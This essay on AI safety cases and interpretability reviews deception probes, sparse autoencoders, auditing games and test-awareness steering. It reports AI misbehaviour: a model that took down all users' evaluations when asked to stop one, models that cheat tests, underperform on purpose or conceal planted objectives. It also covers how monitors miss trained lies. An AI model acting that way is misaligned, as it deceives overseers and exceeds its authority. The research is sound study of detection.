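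Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to account for use outside the tested conditions. Nobody can test other conditions representatively, so they assume the system always fails there. If 0.05 per cent of the robot's encounters fall outside its operational domain, the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.15 per cent. They would estimate that 0.05 per cent from records of past use and expert judgement, because statistics alone are usually not enough.

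Engineers can quantify confidence in a neural network without examining its activations. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai estimated the probability that an unmanned aircraft would stay within 2 metres of the runway's centre line while taxiing. They based the estimate on simulated runs, camera images and the outputs of the neural network that used those images to locate the aircraft. A finding about activations is worth obtaining only if it adds to what such methods already provide.

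### Combining tests with evidence about the design

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to combine test results with evidence about how engineers built a system. Its central result comes from *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013). Let *p* be the probability, judged before testing, that the system has no fault relevant to the claim. If it does have such a fault, it fails in the relevant way with some unknown probability *q* each time it has to act. Otherwise, it never fails in that way. Engineers call each occasion when the system has to act a demand. For the robot, a demand is an encounter with a person in its path.

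Let *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ be the chance that a faulty system gets through *n* demands without failing. Its chance of getting through 2*n* is *x*². Once the system has survived *n* demands, the chance that it survives *n* more is therefore

(*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*²) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*).

Nobody knows *x*, and a guess that seems cautious can be dangerously optimistic. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the assessor treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a faulty robot. Such a robot would fail half the time on average, which seems pessimistic, but it would also almost certainly fail at least once in 3,000 trials. If the robot passes them all, the formula, averaged over those failure rates, gives a 99.98 per cent chance that it will survive 3,000 more encounters.

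Strigini and Povyakalo avoid the guess by finding the value of *x* that gives the lowest answer. At *x* = 0 the answer is 1, because a faulty system would already have failed. At *x* = 1 it is also 1, because the fault never causes a failure. The minimum lies in between, where the derivative is zero:

(1 − *p*)*x*² + 2*px* − *p* = 0, which gives *x* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

Substituting this value into the formula gives a worst-case chance of

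2√*p* / (1 + √*p*).

This is about 83 per cent if *p* is 0.5 and 97 per cent if *p* is 0.9. Strigini and Povyakalo also proved that spreading the probability over several failure rates cannot give a lower answer than the single worst rate, so the result holds whatever the failure rate of a faulty system is.

For *p* = 0.5 and 3,000 trials, the worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in 3,400 encounters. There is a 41 per cent chance that the trials will miss it, yet it is common enough to cause a failure soon afterwards.

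The guarantee weakens as the forecast extends further, but it never falls below *p*, because a system without the fault will never fail. For *p* = 0.95, the worst-case chance of surviving ten times as many demands as in the tests is still about 96 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this could support certifying aircraft in stages. If an aircraft type needs about 100,000 hours without a failure in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing could be enough to begin with. A year without failures then supports a larger fleet the next year.

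A warehouse company could likewise start with a few robots and add more as they accumulate encounters without a failure. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, whose objections Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, accepts expansion in stages only if confidence was justified at the start. He also points out that early users bear more of the risk.

### Where a finding about the network could enter

With conventional software, engineers support *p* by examining the design, for example through static analysis or mathematical proof. Evidence about how a network detects people, and what makes it brake, could play the same part. Suppose the assessor starts with *p* = 0.5 and the engineers' finding is three times as likely for a robot without a relevant fault as for one with a fault. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the worst-case figures for the next 3,000 encounters would be:

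| Evidence about the network | *p* | Chance of no failure, at worst | Chance of a failure, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 83% | 17% |
| One finding | 0.75 | 93% | 7% |
| Two independent findings | 0.90 | 97% | 3% |

With these illustrative numbers, one finding cuts the worst-case chance of a failure by more than half. That would be valuable if someone could justify the numbers.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support a value of *p*. A company could point to similar products, made by the same process, that have run for a long time without a sign of a fault. It could also estimate how many faults a product has before it is checked and what share of them the checks catch. If new robots had two relevant faults on average, and analysis of their internals led engineers to remove 90 per cent of them, an average of 0.2 would remain. If the faults arise independently, the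 chance of a robot having none would then be about 82 per cent. If the analysis caught only half, the chance would be 37 per cent. The company could estimate the catch rate by planting known faults in networks, but that estimate would apply to real faults only if they were about as easy to find as the planted ones.

Critics doubt that anyone can justify a useful value of *p* for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby want *p* above 0.9, and argue that learned systems may lack the structure and design needed to justify such confidence. Kläs and colleagues think faults probably remain in components learned from data. Dong, Huang and colleagues note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that a perfectly robust network would have to withstand every possible disturbance of every input, which is very rarely achievable. If *p*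 is only 0.01, the worst-case chance of surviving another *n* demands is 18 per cent.

A single relevant failure also reduces *p* to zero, since it proves that the system has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers should withdraw it and find out why. But most engineers would expect from the start that a network will occasionally fail.

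The method does not require perfection, which partly answers these critics. Strigini and Povyakalo allow *p* to be the probability that the system's failure rate is tiny rather than zero. If that rate is one in a million and *p* is 0.9, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 3,000 encounters falls only from 97.4 to 97.1 per cent. If the rate is one in 10,000, it falls to 72 per cent. The engineers would therefore need good reason to believe that failures are far rarer than 3,000 trials could show. The edits in the warehouse example cannot provide that reason on their own, since they succeeded in 392 of 400 scenes.

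The engineers could also narrow the claim, for instance by claiming only that no fault stops the robot from braking for a standing adult in daylight. A high value of *p* would then be easier to defend, but they would have to protect everyone else by other means, such as the laser scanner. Dong and colleagues avoid the need to claim perfection by estimating how often a classifier will be wrong. They combine how often it meets each kind of input with how reliably it handles small changes to that input, and offer the result as prior knowledge for a Bayesian calculation.

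Doubts about such numbers extend beyond neural networks. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to check whether confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 safety practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence negatively and one positively. It also cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some of the proposed methods can give implausible results.

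Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with the absolute numbers and use them mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. The robot example supports that use, because the test with kneeling workers is worth more than another test with standing people however the assessor's doubt is split between the two faults. This holds as long as some of the doubt concerns kneeling workers and the kneeling test is just as good at exposing a network that ignores its representation.

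## Can internal evidence show that something dangerous is absent?

So far, every claim about the warehouse robot has been about something the engineers found inside its network. Suppose the safety case also claims that the company's maintenance assistant, a language model, has no hidden objective that would lead it to pass a robot with bad brakes. To support an absence claim like this one, the engineers have to argue that they would have found the objective if it were there.

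Behavioural tests alone cannot show that an assistant has no hidden objective. An assistant without one reports brake tests honestly, but so does an assistant that has one and can tell that engineers are testing it, at least until the tests end. Because honest reports are about equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even a thousand of them barely change the odds.

Searching the activations looks more promising, but a search finds only what its designers know how to look for. Let *s* be the chance that the search would detect a hidden objective if the assistant had one. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10 per cent probability that it does, and that the search never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

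0.1(1 − *s*) / (0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9).

This is 1.1 per cent if *s* is 0.9, 5.3 per cent if *s* is 0.5, and 9.5 per cent if *s* is 0.05, in which case the search was hardly worth running. To measure *s*, the engineers would need many models known to have hidden objectives like the one they fear.

### A safety case built on features

In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched a safety case that relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. It was one of three sketches for models capable enough to sabotage their developers' work, and Grosse warned that none of the three fully succeeds.

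The main tool is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates each list of activations *h* as a weighted sum of directions that it has learned:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each direction *d*ᵢ is a feature, *f*ᵢ is how active it is, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on total activity, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

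The sketch uses these features as follows:

1. **Find the dangerous features.** A "feature of high concern" would be something like the intention to carry out a harmful plan. Researchers look for such features by having an AI system describe what each one responds to. They also instruct the model to misbehave, or steer it towards misbehaviour by changing its activations, and see which features become active.
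2. **Monitor them.** If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times while people use the model, the developer withdraws it and returns to a weaker one. Other features, such as deception, matter only in some contexts, since a model may tell lies in a game without being dangerous.
3. **Try the method on model organisms.** These are models that a red team deliberately gives a known flaw, such as behaving badly only in one specific situation. The red team tries to get them past the tests.

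The sketch also assumes that a model cannot suppress its own features if nobody has trained it against the monitor. Grosse acknowledged that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. One proposed test is to ask models to write a San Francisco travel guide while activating their Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and see whether larger models are better at keeping the activation low.

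The steering tests also have a weakness, because a feature may be a good warning sign even if steering along it does not make the model misbehave. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the features that detect deception can differ from those that control it, as Xun found for other probe directions.

### Finding a feature that almost never activates

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who studies deception in language models, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. These features must almost never activate in ordinary use, because otherwise the developer would keep having to withdraw the model. But an autoencoder learns only from the activations in its training data. If a feature is active once in a billion tokens and the autoencoder trains on 100 million, the chance that the data contain even one example is about 10 per cent. Even then, the autoencoder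 would probably not learn the feature, because representing a single example would barely reduce the training error.

Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways around this problem. Researchers could learn the features from a version of the model from before safety training and hope that they carry over. They could give the model descriptions of harmful behaviour that someone else wrote. They could also tell the model to behave badly, but a model fit for release should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. All these methods depend on a feature learned in one setting also activating when the model misbehaves without being told to. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might find enough evidence to call this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

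The reply was that finding these features is an open problem and may be impossible. Perhaps no single feature reliably indicates danger, and the monitor would need a rule that combines several. For example, it could raise an alarm when the feature for a harmful plan is active and the feature for "these are a fictional character's thoughts" is not. That rule would reduce false alarms when novelists use the model, but it would also miss a harmful plan if the model treated its real situation as a story.

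Coverage is a problem even for common features. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3 per cent of the concepts, and rare ones are the hardest to find.

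Researchers have since compared autoencoders with simple probes on tasks where they have examples. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training prompts. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute to run, and the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose difficult conditions where autoencoders might be expected to help. They at first saw several advantages, but these disappeared against stronger baselines. They mention one study with the opposite result on safety-relevant data, although its baseline probes used only a single token.

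A linear probe requires labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder might reveal a dangerous feature that nobody had thought to look for. The sketch depends most on that ability, which these comparisons don't test. Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out other uses for autoencoders. Still, if autoencoder features are worse than probes at detecting harmful intent when researchers have examples of it, their failure to detect it is weaker evidence that it is absent. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have begun to study which autoencoders produce the most detailed safety features, and note that explaining every feature in detail would be prohibitively expensive.

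### Probes for deception

A model with a hidden objective would probably have to deceive people to keep it hidden, so a reliable deception detector would do much to support a claim that a model has no such objective. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known attempt at a detector in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers present a simple factual statement, such as "the blue whale is the largest mammal", as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then train a linear probe to tell from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement.

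The probe's input excludes the last five tokens of the reply. At "The blue whale is the", the reply could still turn out true or false, so the probe has to learn from the model's apparent intention rather than the truth of the statement.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more elaborate deception. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that trades on an inside tip, against company policy, and then has to answer its manager's questions without being told to lie. In another, the prompt tells the model to do badly on a safety test on purpose. The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96, which is impressive given that it was trained on facts about topics such as whales.

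An alarm also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues aimed for one that only 1 per cent of ordinary, harmless replies would exceed, and reported that the probe then caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found, in *Did you lie?* (2026), that the published code calculated the threshold differently from the published description. When they followed the description, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-play dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The correction does not change the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

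Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is far too high for the rule in Grosse's sketch, under which the developer is supposed to withdraw the model after a handful of alarms. At that rate, a million harmless replies would produce 10,000 alarms.

### One kind of deception or many?

Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets with Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.689, but it was only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know. On that part, the probe usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. The model's small size may explain some of the difference from the original results.

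They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset after testing raised it to 0.797. Yet when they trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) similarly finds that a small Llama model's activations contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest replies on four of the original datasets.

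So deception is decodable, and engineers can build a good probe once they have examples of the deception they want to catch. Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. This makes sense for a monitor, but a claim that deception is absent must also cover the kinds nobody listed.

*Rift* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. Its probe transferred between families of models and between two ways of eliciting lies, role-play and a bluffing game. A version trained only on English lies separated lies from honest replies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, checks on whether reply length could explain the transfer between families had mixed results. All the lies also came from prompts that asked for them, so the result is weak evidence that the probe would work on a model that deceives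 without being asked to.

### Are the test examples really deceptive?

All these scores depend on correctly labelled test examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. The worrying case is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues describe three ways an apparent example of this can turn out to be something else.

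Deceptive behavior may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably does so without trying to make Alice believe anything.

A model that appears to lie may be acting. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. The trading-bot scenario has the same problem, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate character to play.

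Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If the model has accepted the new identity, "I am Qwen" is a mistake rather than a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several remedies. Researchers can label a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning reveals it, but then they never test the detector on deception that the model does not write down. They can train a model to hold a belief and deny it, but they still have to establish that it holds the belief. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently check. In a safety case, this inability to check is an undercutting defeater for a deception score, however high.

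### Probes that detect disobedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, took up the problem of acting. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, whatever character it is playing. Their reason is practical, since a false answer can harm the user either way. They had three models answer factual questions both as an assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 answers.

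At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer broke an instruction. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]". The AUROCs below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

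| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
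| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.170 means that the probe rated the correct answer as more honest in only 17 per cent of pairs. The older probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience as well as lying. The two are easy to confuse because developers train assistants to be honest, so an assistant that lies is usually also disobeying. These probes might therefore rate an assistant as honest when it lied because it was told to.

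The new probe is much better, partly because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to remove the shortcuts they tested for. They expect there are others. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their shortcut tests almost perfectly but still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt, so its errors had a cause they had not identified.

### Lies that come from training

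The maintenance assistant would have acquired a hidden objective in training, not from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues report that two older kinds of detector were close to guessing in many settings when tested on *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies. They also doubt that such results can be taken at face value, because they surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One model that was supposed to believe its user was female still assumed the user was male 23 per cent of the time.

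The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One set uses feminine verb forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Others deliberately give wrong answers to mathematics questions written in English. The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this measure.

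Goldowsky-Dill's probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for, but only 0.52 on lies that models had been trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on this second kind of lie, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

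Goldowsky-Dill's probe retained some information. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. But engineers who don't know whether their assistant lies have no way to choose a better threshold. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching about 5 per cent of lies, and a single result with no alarm would barely change the assessor's 10 per cent estimate. Asking more questions would help only if the probe missed different lies each time, which is unlikely if it misses them all for the same reason.

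The same study's results on prompted lies were more encouraging. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, which they call the weak hope. The strong hope, which they consider far out of reach, is that detectors could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself to outside computers".

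They still describe how the argument would work. A red team builds models that lie, a blue team tries to catch them, and the calculation uses the share of lies that the blue team misses. Applying that share to the real model requires three assumptions. First, the red team must be able to prove that its models are lying. Such proof is itself a kind of lie detection, so the test leaves out lies that nobody can detect. Second, the models must not make their lies easier to spot if they recognise the test. Third, the red team must make its models at least as hard to catch as any that frontier training might produce, despite having far less computing power.

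The number of models tested matters too. If a detector caught all of 13 independently trained liars, the engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it catches at least 79 per cent of such models. To raise that 79 per cent to 95 per cent, they would need it to catch 59 out of 59. Even then, the claim would cover only models like those the red team made. The engineers could write that the assistant shows no sign of an objective of the kinds they had planted, by the methods they had used. That is narrower than the claim in the safety case, so the company would have to limit the harm from other objectives by other means, such as having a mechanic check the brakes.

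### Amodei's case and Nanda's reply

In 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability could become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who once held a similar view, argued the same year that it will probably never be reliable enough to rule out deception in superintelligent systems.

Amodei and Nanda both think that a model's outward behaviour is a poor guide to whether it is deceptive. Amodei compares questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. Nanda accepts the problem but thinks critics hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Researchers also have many more such tests to try. They could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model concludes nobody is testing it, or put the same question to many copies of the model and look for inconsistencies.

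Amodei's next premise is that interpretability can act as an independent check, like an exam paper that students have not seen. Training may push a model to appear well behaved, but it puts no direct pressure on what researchers find inside, as long as developers do not train on those findings. Any measurement can become uninformative once it is a training target, because training may improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure. Nanda grants that a model's internal computation would probably be harder to fake than its answers, but a capable model might still learn to arrange that computation in ways that existing tools cannot read.

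They disagree most about how good the tools can become. Amodei pointed to rapid progress, including a trial in which some teams used interpretability to help find a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model. Amodei bet that something like an MRI scan for AI would arrive within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Nanda replied that researchers cannot easily measure their progress because they have no independent record of what a network is doing. Autoencoders leave errors, and much of a model may consist of messy special cases that are hard to explain. Nanda guessed that deception belongs to the tidier part, but was not sure.

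The last premise is that a clean scan would be reassuring. Amodei wants a check-up with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, which means a high value of *s*. Nanda asks how much of a model researchers would have to understand before they could conclude that deception is absent, and whether even 99.99 per cent would be enough. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. The results on trained liars support this view, at least for the simple probes that Cooney and colleagues tested. They do not show that better tools will fail, and Nanda makes an exception for breakthroughs that large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

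Nanda adds, in a later paper with Smith and Chughtai, that even someone who built an excellent detector would still have to show that it works. Nanda would use interpretability as one of several layers of defence. A probe that needs little compute could screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower check, and it would add protection as long as it did not miss the same cases as the other layers. Amodei also wants to use interpretability alongside other methods, so Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how strong a clean result could ever be as evidence that danger is absent.

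A year after Amodei and Nanda set out their arguments, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They agree with Amodei that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that only pretends to be aligned. But they write that it is still unclear whether current methods for studying a network's mechanisms are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

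## What have audits of model internals established, and who can check them?

Researchers can test a method for finding hidden objectives with an auditing game, in which they plant an objective in a model and ask people to look for it without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known game, which took place at Anthropic.

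The researchers gave their model the objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it can favour odd things. The researchers invented 52 such preferences, including one for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to act on 47 of the preferences. It also acted on the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Anthropic writes in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) that the model then needed intensive further training before it stopped readily revealing its objective.

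Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and activations and search its training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get past the model's concealment, and searches of the training data.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a success for teams with interpretability tools over a team without access to the data. But the teams with the tools also had the data, and the other team had neither, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. The data must have helped a great deal, because the documents described the invented preferences in plain English. A team could have found them by searching for "reward model", without examining any activations. A developer worried about an objective that arose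 by accident would probably have no such documents to search.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four trained for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, some with a milder method and others with a stronger one.

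The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which never saw the training data. It questioned each model in 16 runs with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not use the target's activations, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second language model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than in a chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

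Tools that read or edit activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. The worst tool steered the target towards honesty, which often made it admit to faults it did not have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

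Internal evidence helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. When it used a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about those subjects, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with another internal tool, which describes activations in words, but in 15 with two tools that worked only through prompts.

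In another case, the autoencoder showed relevant features and the agent still failed. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest that it may narrow as agents become more capable. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model, so these results are weak evidence about what a stronger investigator could do with the same tools.

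There is also reason not to assume a fixed ranking of auditing tools. In an earlier auditing game by Taylor and others, investigators who could only send prompts failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Narrow training like that in AuditBench also leaves a small, readable trace in a model's activations, so accidental misalignment may be harder to find by examining a model's internals than these planted behaviours.

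The success rates do not directly measure the chance that an audit would detect a hidden objective, which is *s* in the argument about absence claims. The agent knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, and it always made ten guesses, so it never had to decide whether a model had a planted behaviour at all. Success averaged 22.2 per cent on the hardest group of models. Even if an auditor's chance of detection were that high, with no false alarms, an audit that found nothing would lower a 10 per cent probability of a hidden objective only to 8 per cent.

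### What Anthropic relied on

Developers also audit the models they release. In October 2025, Anthropic finished its first report on sabotage risk, a pilot covering Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025). Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", based on Opus 4's poor reliability at long tasks, its weak ability to deceive, its behaviour in more than a dozen kinds of test, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring. Anthropic wrote that it had not used tools based on model internals "in any significant way".

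By February 2026, evidence from model internals was part of the safety argument for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation of the model. The company thought it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not think the work would catch misbehaviour confined to contexts that nobody had studied. A hidden instruction planted by tampering with the training data would be especially hard to find.

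This is a reasonable way to state an absence claim, because it separates a pervasive goal from a rare one. But the word "likely" needs support, and the report offers four exercises with planted misbehaviour:

| Exercise | Result |
|---|---|
| The auditing game with Claude 3.5 Haiku | Human investigators found the objective |
| Ten versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions to behave oddly | An automated behavioural audit caught 7 |
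| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 trained to be subtly misaligned | The automated audit rated all 4 as worse than normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic | A person working with an automated agent caught all 3, and cleared 2 harmless models |

The samples are small. Seven successes in 10 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 per cent for the true detection rate, and three in three show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is above 37 per cent. The exercises tested a mixture of methods, mostly behavioural, so they are weak evidence of what the interpretability work would catch by itself. The first exercise was the only one in which the researchers worked hard to make the flaw difficult to find. Anthropic had since improved its methods, but had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are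 the most likely to escape detection.

Anthropic wrote that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from them. It combined the audit with claims that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals and that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from this kind of audit. It considered none of the three sufficient alone. Without the interpretability work, the argument would have been weaker but would have had the same structure.

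Monitoring of model internals has since extended to training. *Section 4b*, a published digest of the system card (the document a developer releases with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an automated pipeline sampled transcripts during training and checked features associated with deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. Another page of the digest, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, describes episodes in which the model did damage while carrying out a task. In one episode, a user asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it took down all evaluations for all users. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in such episodes even when the model's written reasoning was ambiguous.

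The features alone are not enough to support the digest's conclusion that the model was internally aware that its actions were deceptive. A feature associated with concealment might also become active when a model reads about concealment or considers how its action will look. Active features are a good reason to examine an episode more closely, but to show that the features contributed to the behaviour, investigators would have to suppress them and see whether the model acted differently.

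### Suppressing "this is a test"

Anthropic did run an experiment of that kind, in which it tried to suppress a model's representation of being tested. This representation matters to nearly every other test, because a model that recognises tests could behave well only while it is being watched. In a common version of the method, researchers record activations on prompts that look like tests and on prompts that look like real use, and take the average difference as a direction. They then subtract a multiple of that direction from the activations while the model runs. Nanda and colleagues made the same kind of edit to a model's representation of the Othello board.

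For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used several such directions and ran most of the evaluations behind its argument both with and without them. This evidence is about how the model represents its own situation rather than the outside world. But it has the right form for a safety case, because the intervention tests a specific defeater, the possibility that the results are good because the model detects that it is being tested.

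Researchers have evidence that the method can work. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write code in a certain style only during tests. When they suppressed its representation of being tested, the model wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even though the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had calculated the direction for that representation from a copy of the model that had not yet learned the habit, so they were in roughly the position of a developer who does not know what a model is hiding.

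If the edit changes nothing in a real audit, that result is reassuring only if the edit reached everything the model uses to recognise tests. The model may hold a second copy of the information, or later layers may restore it, as happened with the edited board in Othello-GPT. Engineers can check for this by asking the edited model whether it is in a test, or by measuring whether a behaviour known to depend on test awareness disappears.

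If suppressing test awareness instead increases misbehaviour, the edit may also have weakened the model's recognition of harmful requests. Test scenarios often contain something suspicious, such as an implausible request for help with a crime, so a direction that separates tests from real use may carry some of that recognition. Suppressing it could make the model more compliant even if it had never behaved differently during tests. Random edits are also needed as a control, because an unrelated edit may increase misbehaviour too. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of scenarios without an edit, 5 per cent after a random edit and 6 per cent after the edit against test awareness, only one percentage point of the increase is specific to test awareness.

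In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made some kinds of misbehaviour more frequent. With Opus 4.6, it found that awareness of testing had a moderate effect, mainly on the model's willingness to cooperate with harmful requests. Anthropic did not think this awareness was hiding important problems, partly because it had also observed the model in real use.

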